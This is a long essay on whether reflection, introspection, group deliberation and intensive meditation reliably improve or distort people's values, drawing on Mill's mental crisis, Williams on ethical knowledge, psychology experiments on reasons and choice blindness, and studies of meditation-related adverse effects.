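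Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect agreement on the details if there are no moral facts. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. People today do agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

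Many societies have abandoned slavery and come to value democracy and the equality of women, which gives some reason to hope that reflection leads people toward the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against reading too much into this. We tend to approve of the trend that produced our own values, and that trend may owe more to industrial economies, or to who won which wars, than to better reasoning. Some of the largest past improvements also happened because the people who suffered wrongs protested against them, which chickens on factory farms cannot do. Past progress is therefore weak evidence that further reflection will bring everyone to the same values, though none of this shows that moral progress is an illusion.

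### Compromise without full agreement

People may not need to agree if they can bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a very good future if the best futures are hard to reach. For example, most people might want a pleasant, recognizably human civilization, while a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. On this view, a small part of humanity, perhaps as little as one person in a million when weighted by power, might be enough if they reached the right values and cared about acting on them.

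Reflection can make bargains easier. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and start to fight over it. When they think about why they want it, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. In London and Mohseni's bargaining model, the gains are greatest when the two sides care about entirely different parts of what they are dividing. Similar values can therefore be harder to reconcile than different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who want the world to worship different gods, either of whom could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

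The hardest cases are views on which more resources are always better and the last galaxy is worth as much as the first. Groups that hold different views of this kind usually have little to offer each other, and each gets roughly what its power can secure. Threats are another danger. If one side cares about animal suffering and the other doesn't, the second can threaten to cause a great deal of it unless the first gives in. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good in the future.

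MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, a large change but not a confident forecast. Compromise also requires several parties with different values and enough power to bargain. If a handful of people control everything, there may be no one to bargain for the best values. Christiano's single simulated deliberator may have the same weakness.

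## Can ordinary thinking about one's values weaken or distort them?

A simulated agent can drop one of its commitments while reflecting, but it can't lose interest in all of them at once. John Stuart Mill experienced something close to this total loss of interest when he was twenty. Since fifteen he had wanted to be "a reformer of the world", and he had staked his happiness on that aim. In his *Autobiography*, Mill writes that in the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant, and found that he would not.

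If the end no longer attracted him, he could see no reason to care about the means. His gloom deepened for some months. He kept working from habit, and wrote and gave speeches at a debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing about them. He still believed that sympathy with other people and concern for mankind were the surest sources of happiness, but believing it didn't make him feel them. His case was a breakdown, though outwardly a mild one, in the sense that he lost his motivation while keeping his opinions about what was worth wanting.

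Mill blamed the habit of analysis. His father had taught him that people come to love or hate things by association, so a good education uses praise and blame to attach pleasure to whatever benefits everyone. Mill now thought these attachments artificial. Someone trained to take ideas apart will notice that the public good and his own pleasure have happened to go together, and the link will weaken. But links that exist in nature, such as those between causes and effects, become clearer under analysis. Mill compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder "but no sail", because he thought the habit makes a person better at choosing means but weakens the desire for ends.

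Within about half a year, Mill read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which Marmontel, as a boy, resolves to be everything to his family after his father's death. Mill wept and realized that he could still feel. Ordinary pleasures slowly came back, with relapses that sometimes lasted months. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems convinced him that a person who also cultivates his feelings has nothing to fear from analysis. He went on analysing for the rest of his life, but concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something other than happiness.

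Mill's diagnosis is hard to check. He was already "in a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, so low mood may have produced both his answer and the theory that explained it. He may also have left things out. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the *Autobiography* notoriously guarded and notes that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from an earlier draft.

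Mill's reasoning during the crisis is more informative than his theory of it. He decided that the flaw he saw in his life must be in life itself, and that people might stop enjoying anything once reformers had removed all struggle and want. He also worried that composers would run out of tunes. An ideal adviser in this condition might have told the younger Mill that reform wasn't worth the trouble, and could have given arguments for that view. Dwelling on the problem made it seem more hopeless to Mill, and his recovery began with a book he happened to pick up.

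### Can reflection destroy knowledge?

Mill lost feelings but kept his beliefs. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can also make people lose ethical knowledge.

Williams's argument concerns thick concepts, his term for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as courage, brutality or infidelity. To call someone unfaithful is to condemn them, but as A. W. Moore explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, the speaker has to withdraw the charge if the person never broke any agreement. Similarly, people in a village with a rich concept of what a host owes a guest might agree that a man disgraced himself by turning a traveller away, then change their minds when they learn that there was fever in his house. Williams would say that these villagers have ethical knowledge.

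Then they begin to ask whether anyone should think in terms of hosts and guests at all, or whether the custom only made sense before there were inns. Some stop using the concept, so they can no longer make their old judgements, even though they haven't discovered that those judgements were false. Williams thought reflection often leads people to give up traditional concepts in this way, and he doubted that it supplies new ethical knowledge to replace what they lose.

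Critics have called this incoherent, because if the villagers knew that the man had disgraced himself, then he had, and their reflective grandchildren ought to agree. Moore (2024), in *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection*, defends Williams by treating ethical knowledge as knowledge from a point of view. On that reading, the grandchildren no longer share the villagers' point of view, so they have lost the knowledge without refuting anything.

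Scanlon also questions how special thick concepts are. He cites Samuel Scheffler's observation that ethical theories use concepts with considerable factual content too, such as well-being, consent and rights to privacy. The grandchildren may have lost the concept of a disgraced host but gained the concept of consent, which lets them see wrongs that the village overlooked. This is a good answer to the claim that we gain nothing from reflection in return for what we lose. Some losses are welcome, such as the ability to tell which women are "unchaste". Williams himself wasn't nostalgic. At a 1998 *Seminar with Bernard Williams* in Leuven, a questioner quoted his remark that it is "too late" to ask why we should reflect.

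His argument is still a problem for the assumption that later judgements deserve more trust. A person who has stopped using a concept is in a poor position to judge whether she was right to stop, because she no longer sees the cases it applied to as she used to.

### Giving reasons for a preference

Psychologists have tested whether asking yourself why you like something can change how much you like it, which is a small version of Mill's suspicion. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people offer whatever comes to mind and sounds plausible. They may then adopt the attitude those reasons imply.

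Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and then rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The rankings of the students who gave reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, drawn from a book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives grounds for caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle much.

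In the second experiment, 243 students read about nine psychology courses. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, another rated every piece of information, and a third simply read. Wilson and Schooler report that both kinds of introspection led to choices that matched expert opinion less well, the "experts" being students who had already taken the courses. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Thinking Too Much*, rating everything worsened choices the most. The students who gave reasons didn't differ significantly from the controls in how they rated the courses, but they were less likely to register for the good ones.

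Experts' tastes are a doubtful standard, because a student who prefers the "worse" jam has made no mistake if she enjoys it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore judged choices by people's own later satisfaction. They showed 43 women a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then privately picked a poster to take home.

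Of the 21 controls, 20 took an art poster (95 per cent), compared with 14 of the 22 women who had given reasons (64 per cent). About three and a half weeks later, a caller asked them questions that included whether they still had the poster, whether it was hung up and how much they liked it. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, the controls scored 0.26 and the women who had given reasons scored −0.26.

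Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say what is nice about a joke than about a Monet. The women who gave reasons found about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and they rated the posters accordingly. Once the poster was on the wall, they forgot the reasons and their usual taste returned. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses. This explanation fits less well with the fact that women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also somewhat less satisfied than the controls, nearly all of whom took art posters too, and the groups are too small to establish why.

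These women may have changed what they liked rather than misjudged it. Bortolotti contrasts Wilson's view with that of the philosopher Richard Moran, who holds that deliberating is a way of making up your mind, so the attitude you reach is your own. On Moran's view, someone who considers the posters and decides on the cat now prefers the cat. But on average the women who gave reasons were less happy with their decisions a few weeks later, which suggests that any change in their taste didn't last.

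More thinking doesn't seem to make the effect bigger. In *Why Do I Love Thee?* (Wilson and Kraft, 1993), a study of dating relationships, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. This is mildly reassuring, because small shifts might add up in a path-dependent process. But the extra sessions didn't undo the change either.

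The kind of thinking matters a good deal. In *How Do I Love Thee*, Slatcher and Pennebaker asked one member of each of 86 dating couples to write for 20 minutes a day on three days. Some wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings about the relationship, and the rest wrote about their daily activities. Three months later, 34 of the 44 couples in the feelings group were still together (77 per cent), compared with 22 of the 42 in the daily activities group (52 per cent). Staying together isn't always a good thing, and the couples who did were about equally satisfied in both groups. But exploring feelings about the relationship did not lead more couples to break up.

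Hixon and Swann (1993), in *Self-reflection, self-insight, and interpersonal choices*, also found benefits from reflection. People who had time to reflect on themselves gave self-ratings that agreed better with their friends' opinions of them. Thinking about what they were like helped more than thinking about why they were that way.

The jam and poster experiments were small, and there is little sign that anyone has repeated them. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, which is far from complete, does not list the jam study on its page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* or the poster study on its page for the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The popular idea that people should trust their unconscious has weaker support. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that 60 per cent of people chose the best of several fictional cars after a distraction,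 compared with 25 per cent after deliberating. When another Dutch team tested almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) tested moral judgments, which are closer to values than a taste in jam is. In the first of three experiments, 165 people judged 48 moral dilemmas. Half followed their gut reactions, and half thought about reasons and expected to have to justify some of their answers. The dilemmas varied separately in whether an action would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required it. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people's answers depend more on the norms, but it had no consistent effect on how much they depended on the consequences. This surprised many psychologists, who had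 associated reflection with maximizing good outcomes. The third experiment also included people who thought about their intuitions. This didn't have the same effect as thinking about reasons, so the effect wasn't just due to thinking more.

These results don't show whether the reflective answers were better. Dilemmas have no expert ratings to compare the answers with, and participants don't live with their choices, so they can't report later whether they are still satisfied.

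### Defending choices one never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues discovered a more drastic failure of self-knowledge, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they usually explained why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected, sometimes by pointing to features that only that face had.

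People can also be led to argue against moral opinions they have just stated. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 volunteers mark how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. A trick clipboard then reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

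Some of these changes last for at least a week. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers about political issues in the same way and then asked only some of them to give arguments. Both groups' opinions later moved towards the false answers, and the people who had given arguments moved considerably further. The researchers replicated the result with 232 people. This is worrying for any procedure that relies on whoever is reflecting to notice errors, because here reasoning moved people further towards the error.

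There are limits to how far people's preferences can be shifted. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, concede that no psychologist's trick would make anyone prefer a death sentence. Strongly held opinions are also generally harder to alter without the person noticing. In a Swedish study before the 2010 election, up to 48 per cent of participants became willing to consider switching between the left and right coalitions after researchers altered their survey answers, but a later experiment in Argentina found no change in how people meant to vote.

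### Philosophers and the order of cases

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked several hundred philosophers to judge pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Those who read about pushing a man in front of a trolley before reading about diverting the trolley were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people, despite philosophers' practice in reflecting on moral cases. It also influenced which general principles they went on to endorse, such as the doctrine that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

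This is a real instance of path dependence in reflective equilibrium, since the principles people accepted depended partly on which page came first.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for anything that would reduce the effect. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. That didn't help, and neither did familiarity with the trolley problem. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on these issues, were as susceptible as the others. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists for five biases and got slightly more hopeful results. Some of the biases affected the ethicists, but in some cases less than they affected laypeople.

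A short pause in an online questionnaire is a poor substitute for the reflection Rawls had in mind, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't check whether the philosophers held the same opinions a month later. The experiments on reasons and choice blindness are similarly limited, because they measure ratings, choices and opinions, usually within an hour and at most over a few months. No experimenter has randomly assigned people to spend years questioning a basic value, such as caring about their families, so we can't learn from these studies how often prolonged reflection changes what people care about for its own sake. The studies do show that people can misjudge their own attitudes without noticing, and that confidence and training are weak protection against this.

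### Thinking in groups

Other people can point out what a lone thinker misses, unless they miss it too. When like-minded people discuss a question, they often end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards, an effect called group polarization. Most of the arguments they hear support that view, and people also like to be seen holding views the group admires.

In a study published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty Colorado residents discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. People's anonymous answers shifted too, so they weren't merely being polite.

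James Fishkin and colleagues found the opposite at America in One Room, a 2019 event where more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. The event was a deliberative poll, a method Fishkin designed to find out what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. Compared with a control group, participants moved closer together across party lines and felt less hostile towards the other side.

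| | Colorado groups | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Who talked together | People from the same side of politics | A national sample of voters from all sides |
| Information | Whatever the members brought with them | Balanced briefing materials, and questions to experts who disagreed |
| Running the discussion | The group itself | A trained moderator |
| Result asked of the group | A joint verdict, if possible | None |

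The two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which differences matter. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) separated two of them in Finland. They sorted people by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to mixed or like-minded groups. All the groups had briefing materials, moderators and rules for discussion. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. Good rules may therefore prevent much of the polarization, even among people who start on the same side.

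The organizers of a deliberative poll choose the experts and decide what counts as balanced, so they have some influence over participants' conclusions. About a year after America in One Room, a weekend of discussion, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants had voted differently from the control group, and traced the difference to greater political engagement. However, the researchers had asked about policies, parties and voting, not about what people valued for its own sake.

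## What does intensive meditation do to motivation, identity and functioning?

Some meditators spend ten thousand hours examining their own minds, which is more than any psychologist could pay volunteers to do. Meditation is deliberate training of attention, for instance by following the breath or watching thoughts come and go. Many people take it up to feel calmer, but Buddhists have traditionally meditated to reach spiritual liberation and insight into the nature of reality, with well-being as a side effect, according to *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). A serious practitioner therefore expects to think of herself differently, and perhaps to want different things. Researchers have also recorded how often problems occur, which makes meditation the best-studied case of people deliberately remaking their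 own minds.

Intensive meditation only partly resembles the reflection that philosophers have in mind. Someone following her breath isn't testing moral principles against cases in the way Rawls described. The nearest equivalent is what researchers call deconstructive meditation, which includes vipassanā, or insight practice. Its aim is closer to self-modification than to moral argument. Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, describe that aim as dissolving the implicit belief that things, including the self, have an independent existence.

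### Sixty people who ran into trouble

*The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. The researchers interviewed 73 Western Buddhist meditators and kept 60 for analysis, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. They excluded, among others, four people who had nothing difficult to report and four whose experiences had another sufficient explanation. The 60 were mostly white, American and highly educated. More than half taught meditation themselves, and 43 per cent had practised for over 10,000 hours. The researchers also interviewed 32 experts (teachers and clinicians) about what they had seen in their students and patients. Eleven people gave interviews in both roles.

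The researchers deliberately looked for difficult cases. They approached experienced teachers, who put them in touch with students who had struggled, and many of those students suggested others. All 60 participants had difficulties because the study admitted nobody else. The study can therefore help explain how such difficulties arise, but its percentages don't measure the risk to an ordinary meditator.

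To judge whether meditation might have caused the experiences, Lindahl and colleagues used criteria that health agencies apply to suspected side effects when there are no trials to consult. Six of these came from the meditators' own answers:

- 93 per cent attributed the experience to meditation.
- 85 per cent had it during meditation or soon afterwards.
- 58 per cent said that meditation had made existing symptoms worse.
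- 88 per cent had the same or a similar experience more than once.
- 60 per cent found that it eased when they meditated less.
- 61 per cent found that it came back when they resumed.

Five more criteria concerned earlier published reports, the experts' judgement, the lack of another sufficient cause, agreement among the meditators, and agreement between meditators and experts. The study left two of the 13 standard criteria for later: whether more meditation produces more of the effect, and whether a known biological mechanism could explain it.

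On average, people met 4.2 of the six personal criteria, and the usual threshold for "possibly related" is two. The return of symptoms when someone resumes meditating is the strongest evidence of the six, because coincidence is unlikely to produce the same symptoms twice. One woman with no psychiatric diagnosis but a history of sexual abuse became paranoid on a ten-day retreat and was hospitalized. She recovered, started meditating again three weeks later, and was paranoid again after about three days. However, the answers are recollections, sometimes from years later, and most of the people giving them already blamed meditation. The answers suggest that meditation probably contributed to at least some of these cases, but they can't show how much it contributed to each one.

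### Changed goals and lost motivation

Lindahl and colleagues sorted what people told them into 59 kinds of experience in seven domains.

| Domain | Reported by | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 93% | Changed worldview (48%), delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs (47%) |
| Perceptual | 78% | Hallucinations, visions or illusions (42%) |
| Affective (emotions) | 100% | Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia (82%), positive feelings (75%) |
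| Somatic (the body) | 88% | Surges of energy (63%), changes in sleep (62%) |
| Conative (motivation) | 82% | Changed motivation or goals (78%), loss of enjoyment or drive (18%) |
| Sense of self | 75% | Changed boundary between self and world (53%), loss of the sense of agency (25%) |
| Social | 90% | Impaired social life (50%), impaired work (42%) |

The results on motivation bear most directly on values. Forty-seven people reported a change in their motivation or goals. Eleven reported that they no longer wanted to do things they used to enjoy, or had lost the drive to pursue goals, much as Mill did at twenty. So even in a group chosen for their difficulties, at least 36 people changed in motivation or goals without reporting that kind of loss.

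However, a new goal isn't always a new value. Someone who started meditating to sleep better and now hopes for enlightenment may have learned what meditation is for without changing what they fundamentally care about. The figure also combines changes that people welcomed with changes they regretted. In a narrower category that comes closer to values, thirteen people (22 per cent) had come to think of themselves differently over time, often in connection with their identities, worldviews, values or goals.

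Other changes threatened people's ability to judge. A third of people reported changes in executive functioning, chiefly trouble concentrating or remembering. For seven people, perceptions became disconnected from concepts, so that they might see a thing without its usual meaning. Fifteen people lost their sense of agency and no longer felt that anyone was performing their actions, sometimes including walking and even speaking. This loss may do less damage than the other changes, because a person can have that feeling and still speak sensibly.

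Many of the 60 had clearly broken down, at least for a time. Seventeen per cent reported being suicidal, and the same share needed hospital treatment. Seventy-three per cent had moderate or severe impairment in some part of their lives. The difficulties typically lasted one to three years, though some passed in days and others lasted more than a decade.

Only some of these meditators were vulnerable beginners who practised too much without a teacher. Three-quarters were working with a teacher when the trouble started, about a third had a psychiatric history, and a quarter had already practised for more than ten years. Seventy-two per cent ran into difficulty during or just after a retreat, and 41 per cent were meditating for ten hours a day or more, but a quarter were meditating for an hour a day or less.

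### When insight is a symptom

A false insight is harder to notice than a loss of concentration, because it feels like progress. Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *I was trying to save the world*, returned to the interviews after adding eight more meditators and one more expert. Of the 68 meditators, 33 (49 per cent) had experienced what the researchers call delusion-like ideas. This broad category includes beliefs that many Buddhists would accept, such as being in contact with a teacher who has no body. The most common type was a sense of special knowledge. Seven people had grandiose ideas about their own importance or abilities.

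In a mild example of this pattern, a meditator on retreat became certain of exactly what to do about a job and thought it was a wonderful insight. The plan seemed absurd as soon as the retreat ended and the meditator returned to ordinary life.

A 23-year-old man fared worse on his fourth ten-day retreat. The first three had only good effects, and he approached this one with more determination. Around the eighth day he began to have visions of sacrificing himself to save mankind. At first he thought this was crazy, but then he could no longer recognize the visions as products of his own mind. He came to believe that the retreat was a "set-up" designed to test him. A teacher suggested that he go to hospital, and the assistant who drove him there left the decision to him. He took this as part of the test and refused to go in. He treated each attempt to correct him as further evidence for his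 belief. The ideas faded over six months, without medication or a diagnosis.

Years of practice did not obviously protect people from delusion-like ideas. Fourteen of the 33 people with such ideas had meditated regularly for more than ten years before their difficulties began, compared with seven of the other 35. Psychiatric histories were about equally common in the two groups. Meditation teachers were less likely to report delusion-like ideas, but they may have been less willing to admit to them, or people with such ideas may be less likely to become teachers.

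The ideas persisted outside formal meditation for 27 of the 33 people, and 22 described distress or disruption. Nine took antipsychotic medication and four were hospitalized. These people had thought at length about the nature of their own minds, and for a while their judgment was worse than when they started. Silence, isolation and short sleep on retreats may have contributed as much as the meditation did.

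### How often does it happen?

Surveys and trials can give rates, but these depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. In 1992 Shapiro specifically asked 27 long-term vipassanā practitioners on an intensive retreat about bad effects. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) reports that 63 per cent described at least one, such as confusion, alienation or negative emotion, while over 80 per cent described benefits. Two people stopped meditating because of severe disorientation and depression. According to Lindahl and colleagues, one person was hospitalised with psychosis. These outcomes are serious, but in a group of 27 each person changes the rate by almost four percentage points.

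Pauly and colleagues used a single question to ask 1,370 regular meditators from many countries whether they had ever had particularly unpleasant experiences that they thought meditation might have caused. Those who said yes rated the severity. Most effects were mild or moderate, but 0.9 per cent of the whole sample reported very severe effects with lasting consequences, and 0.2 per cent (three people) reported effects that threatened their lives or put them in hospital.

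Two American surveys tried to reach a more typical population. Goldberg and colleagues screened 953 adults for *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (2021) and followed up 434 who had ever meditated. They name childhood adversity and the amount of meditation as possible risk factors for adverse effects. Van Dam, Targett and colleagues surveyed 886 adults with varying amounts and types of meditation experience for *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (2025). Scimex's summary of the results, *Greater awareness on risks and benefits of meditation needed*, reports that 96 per cent had had some unusual experience, such as great bliss or a loss of the boundary between themselves and others. Unusual experiences are therefore close to normal among meditators, and most don't impair anyone.

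Trials can count problems as they arise instead of relying on distant memories. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, followed users of a meditation app in two trials. In the first, 315 students with symptoms of anxiety or depression were meant to meditate for 20 minutes a day for two weeks. Of these, 27.9 per cent reported challenging, difficult or distressing experiences that they attributed to meditation, and 6.7 per cent (21 people) reported some impairment, which lasted a day or less for 14 of them. The second trial followed 396 distressed adults for four weeks. Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, randomly assigned 5,049 British and American adults to a single five- or ten-minute session of meditation or ordinary internet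 use.

| Study | People and period | One general question | Checklist | Impairment or severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauly and colleagues | 1,370 regular meditators, lifetime | 22% | Not used | 13% at least moderately distressing |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 434 Americans who had ever meditated, lifetime | 32% | 50% | |
| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 American meditators | | 58% had an adverse effect | 9% impaired |
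| Beloborodova and colleagues, first trial | 315 students, two weeks | 28% | 65% | 7% impaired |
| Beloborodova and colleagues, second trial | 396 adults, four weeks | 10% | 42% | 3% impaired |
| Simonsson and colleagues | 5,049 adults, one session | 4%, about the same with or without meditation | Not used | |

How researchers ask the question explains much of the spread. In Goldberg's survey, the same people reported far more on a checklist than in answer to one general question, and so did the students. A checklist reminds people of experiences they would otherwise leave out, but it also picks up experiences they don't mind. In the second app trial, 166 people ticked at least one item, but only 73 of them had found any of the experiences distressing. On average, people who had become more sensitive to sound found the change fairly pleasant.

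The wording of the question also affects how many people report problems. In their second trial, Beloborodova and colleagues dropped "challenging" and "difficult" from the general question, because those words also describe activities like learning the violin, and asked only about distress. The rate fell from 28 to 10 per cent. But the checklist rate fell as well, so the adults in the second trial probably did have fewer problems than the students in the first.

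A survey of regular meditators leaves out people who had a bad time and gave up. Only 16 per cent of those who opened Pauly's questionnaire finished it, and people with notable experiences to report may have been more likely to finish. The app trials accepted only people with little meditation experience and excluded anyone who had attended a retreat. The second trial also excluded people with a history of psychosis or mania. Its low rates are reassuring for app users but don't apply to the people Lindahl interviewed.

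These studies don't settle whether more practice is riskier. Among the students, neither the number of minutes nor the number of days had a significant effect on how many problems they reported. But few of them would have meditated for more than half an hour a day, so the trial couldn't have detected a danger that only begins at ten hours a day. In Pauly's survey, people who had been on a retreat had nearly twice the odds of reporting an unpleasant experience, though not a more severe one. But they had also had more time for something to go wrong, and some may have gone on retreat to get help with existing difficulties. In the single-session trial, ten minutes led to more distress than five, but the difference didn't depend significantly on whether people were meditating or browsing the internet.

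People may also blame meditation for distress they would have had anyway. In the second app trial, 31 people completed only a five-minute introductory meditation, and 16 listened to the lessons without meditating. These 47 people reported problems at about the same rate as everyone else. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so some harm from meditation could have gone unnoticed. But three earlier randomized trials that Beloborodova and colleagues cite support the same suspicion, because people given digital meditation training were less likely to get worse than people on a waiting list.

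Short, guided meditation therefore looks fairly safe for most people. Across the two app trials, four of 711 participants (0.6 per cent) reported impairment lasting more than a week. Nobody has comparably good figures for intensive practice. Ofori Ward and colleagues are following 600 beginners for a year and expect to publish in January 2028, but few beginners will meditate for ten hours a day, so the study will probably not provide those figures.

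None of these rates measures changes in values. The surveys were designed to find distress and impairment, so someone who had calmly stopped caring about their work might have had nothing to report. Pauly and colleagues asked which of the seven domains an unpleasant experience belonged to, but didn't analyse motivation or sense of self separately. In the student trial, trouble enjoying things was the least common of the ten problems on the checklist, which is the trial's one small piece of evidence on motivation.

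### What Buddhists already knew

Buddhist writers described many of these problems long before psychologists did. Zen teachers speak of "Zen sickness", a prolonged, illness-like condition that certain ways of practising can cause. They call disturbing side effects such as visions makyō, which some take as signs of progress. Tibetan Buddhists use the term nyams for passing experiences ranging from bliss to paranoia. The nineteenth-century Tibetan teacher Düdjom Lingpa described meditators who compulsively search birdsong for omens addressed to them. Solomonova and colleagues report a similar case, in which a woman driving home from a retreat thought the road signs were speaking to her.

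The most useful of these warnings concern pleasant experiences. In the Theravāda tradition, "corruptions of insight" are blissful states that a meditator mistakes for real understanding. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a Buddhist text from about the eighth century, lists fifty deceptive states. In one, the meditator wrongly believes he has reached full realization and looks down on everyone, until "even all the Buddhas are nothing to him". In another, he feels such dread that he wants to die. The text calls this harmless if he knows its cause, but dangerous if he takes it for holiness.

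Lindahl and colleagues caution that such texts often aim to instruct or to win arguments, so they aren't case reports. The texts are still relevant to anyone who relies on idealized reflection. People drawing on centuries of experience in changing the mind concluded that a strong feeling of having understood is poor evidence of understanding, and that the person who has it may be the last to notice the mistake. In terms of the four conditions, they doubted that later judgements always deserve more trust than earlier ones, and they relied on texts and teachers to correct errors.

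### Is losing the self a harm?

A Buddhist teacher could reply that the researchers have counted some successes as failures. If the purpose of meditation is to see through the self, a student who stops feeling like a separate person has achieved it. Lindahl and colleagues take this objection seriously. They found little agreement on which experiences were goals of practice and which were side effects, and people reported feeling anything from joy to terror when the boundary between self and world dissolved.

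The reply works well for someone who wanted the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, since both the earlier and the later self approve. It works less well for an office worker who wanted help with stress. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that some bad reactions come from this mismatch between what people hoped for and what the tradition's practices are meant to do. The reply doesn't cover the people who became suicidal or couldn't do their jobs, unless one thinks awakening is worth any harm.

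The ability to function depends partly on the setting. Some changes in perception and emotion gave people no trouble on retreat but got in the way once they returned to their jobs and families. Nearly half of the 60 people reported difficulty with this transition. Someone who can hardly follow a conversation may function well enough in a silent monastery. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, Van Dam proposes treating distress that disrupts daily life as a red flag. This test is sensible, but it takes the person's ordinary life as the standard, and some people meditate to leave that life behind.

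Teachers, doctors and relatives help decide what counts as harm, and they often disagree. The woman who became paranoid on retreat asked her main teacher whether she was going crazy. He told her to keep meditating on emptiness for the benefit of all people. A second teacher said that progress should make her happy, not afraid, and her boyfriend suggested that she stop. She continued, and was in hospital within days of getting home.

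A Zen centre handled a similar problem more firmly. A student with bipolar disorder who had stopped taking lithium came to believe that his teacher had chosen him as successor. He roared at a nun who was prompting him to get up for walking meditation, and when he later began laughing hysterically, a monk told him to leave and walked him to his car. The student could return only when he was stable and had a psychiatrist's note. He stayed away for 25 years, then took up a gentler practice with no reported ill effects. He still can't tell whether some of what he experienced was illness or *satori*, the Zen term for awakening.

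The severity of an episode didn't determine how people interpreted it. Of the 33 meditators with delusion-like ideas, seven regarded the experience as psychiatric. Fifteen had received psychiatric care or a diagnosis but thought the experience was at least partly religious, and 11 had never used a psychiatric explanation or had rejected one. Most of the experts who had seen such ideas in students treated them as a warning, but three considered some of the ideas normal. One said that a remark that would be alarming in a grocery store might not be on a retreat.

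A teacher who expects strange experiences can keep a frightened student from panicking, but that expectation can also delay treatment. This may be why people in Lindahl and colleagues' study named teachers as both a cause of their difficulties and a remedy. A teacher who shares the student's idea of progress may also miss the student's errors.

### People who were glad of it

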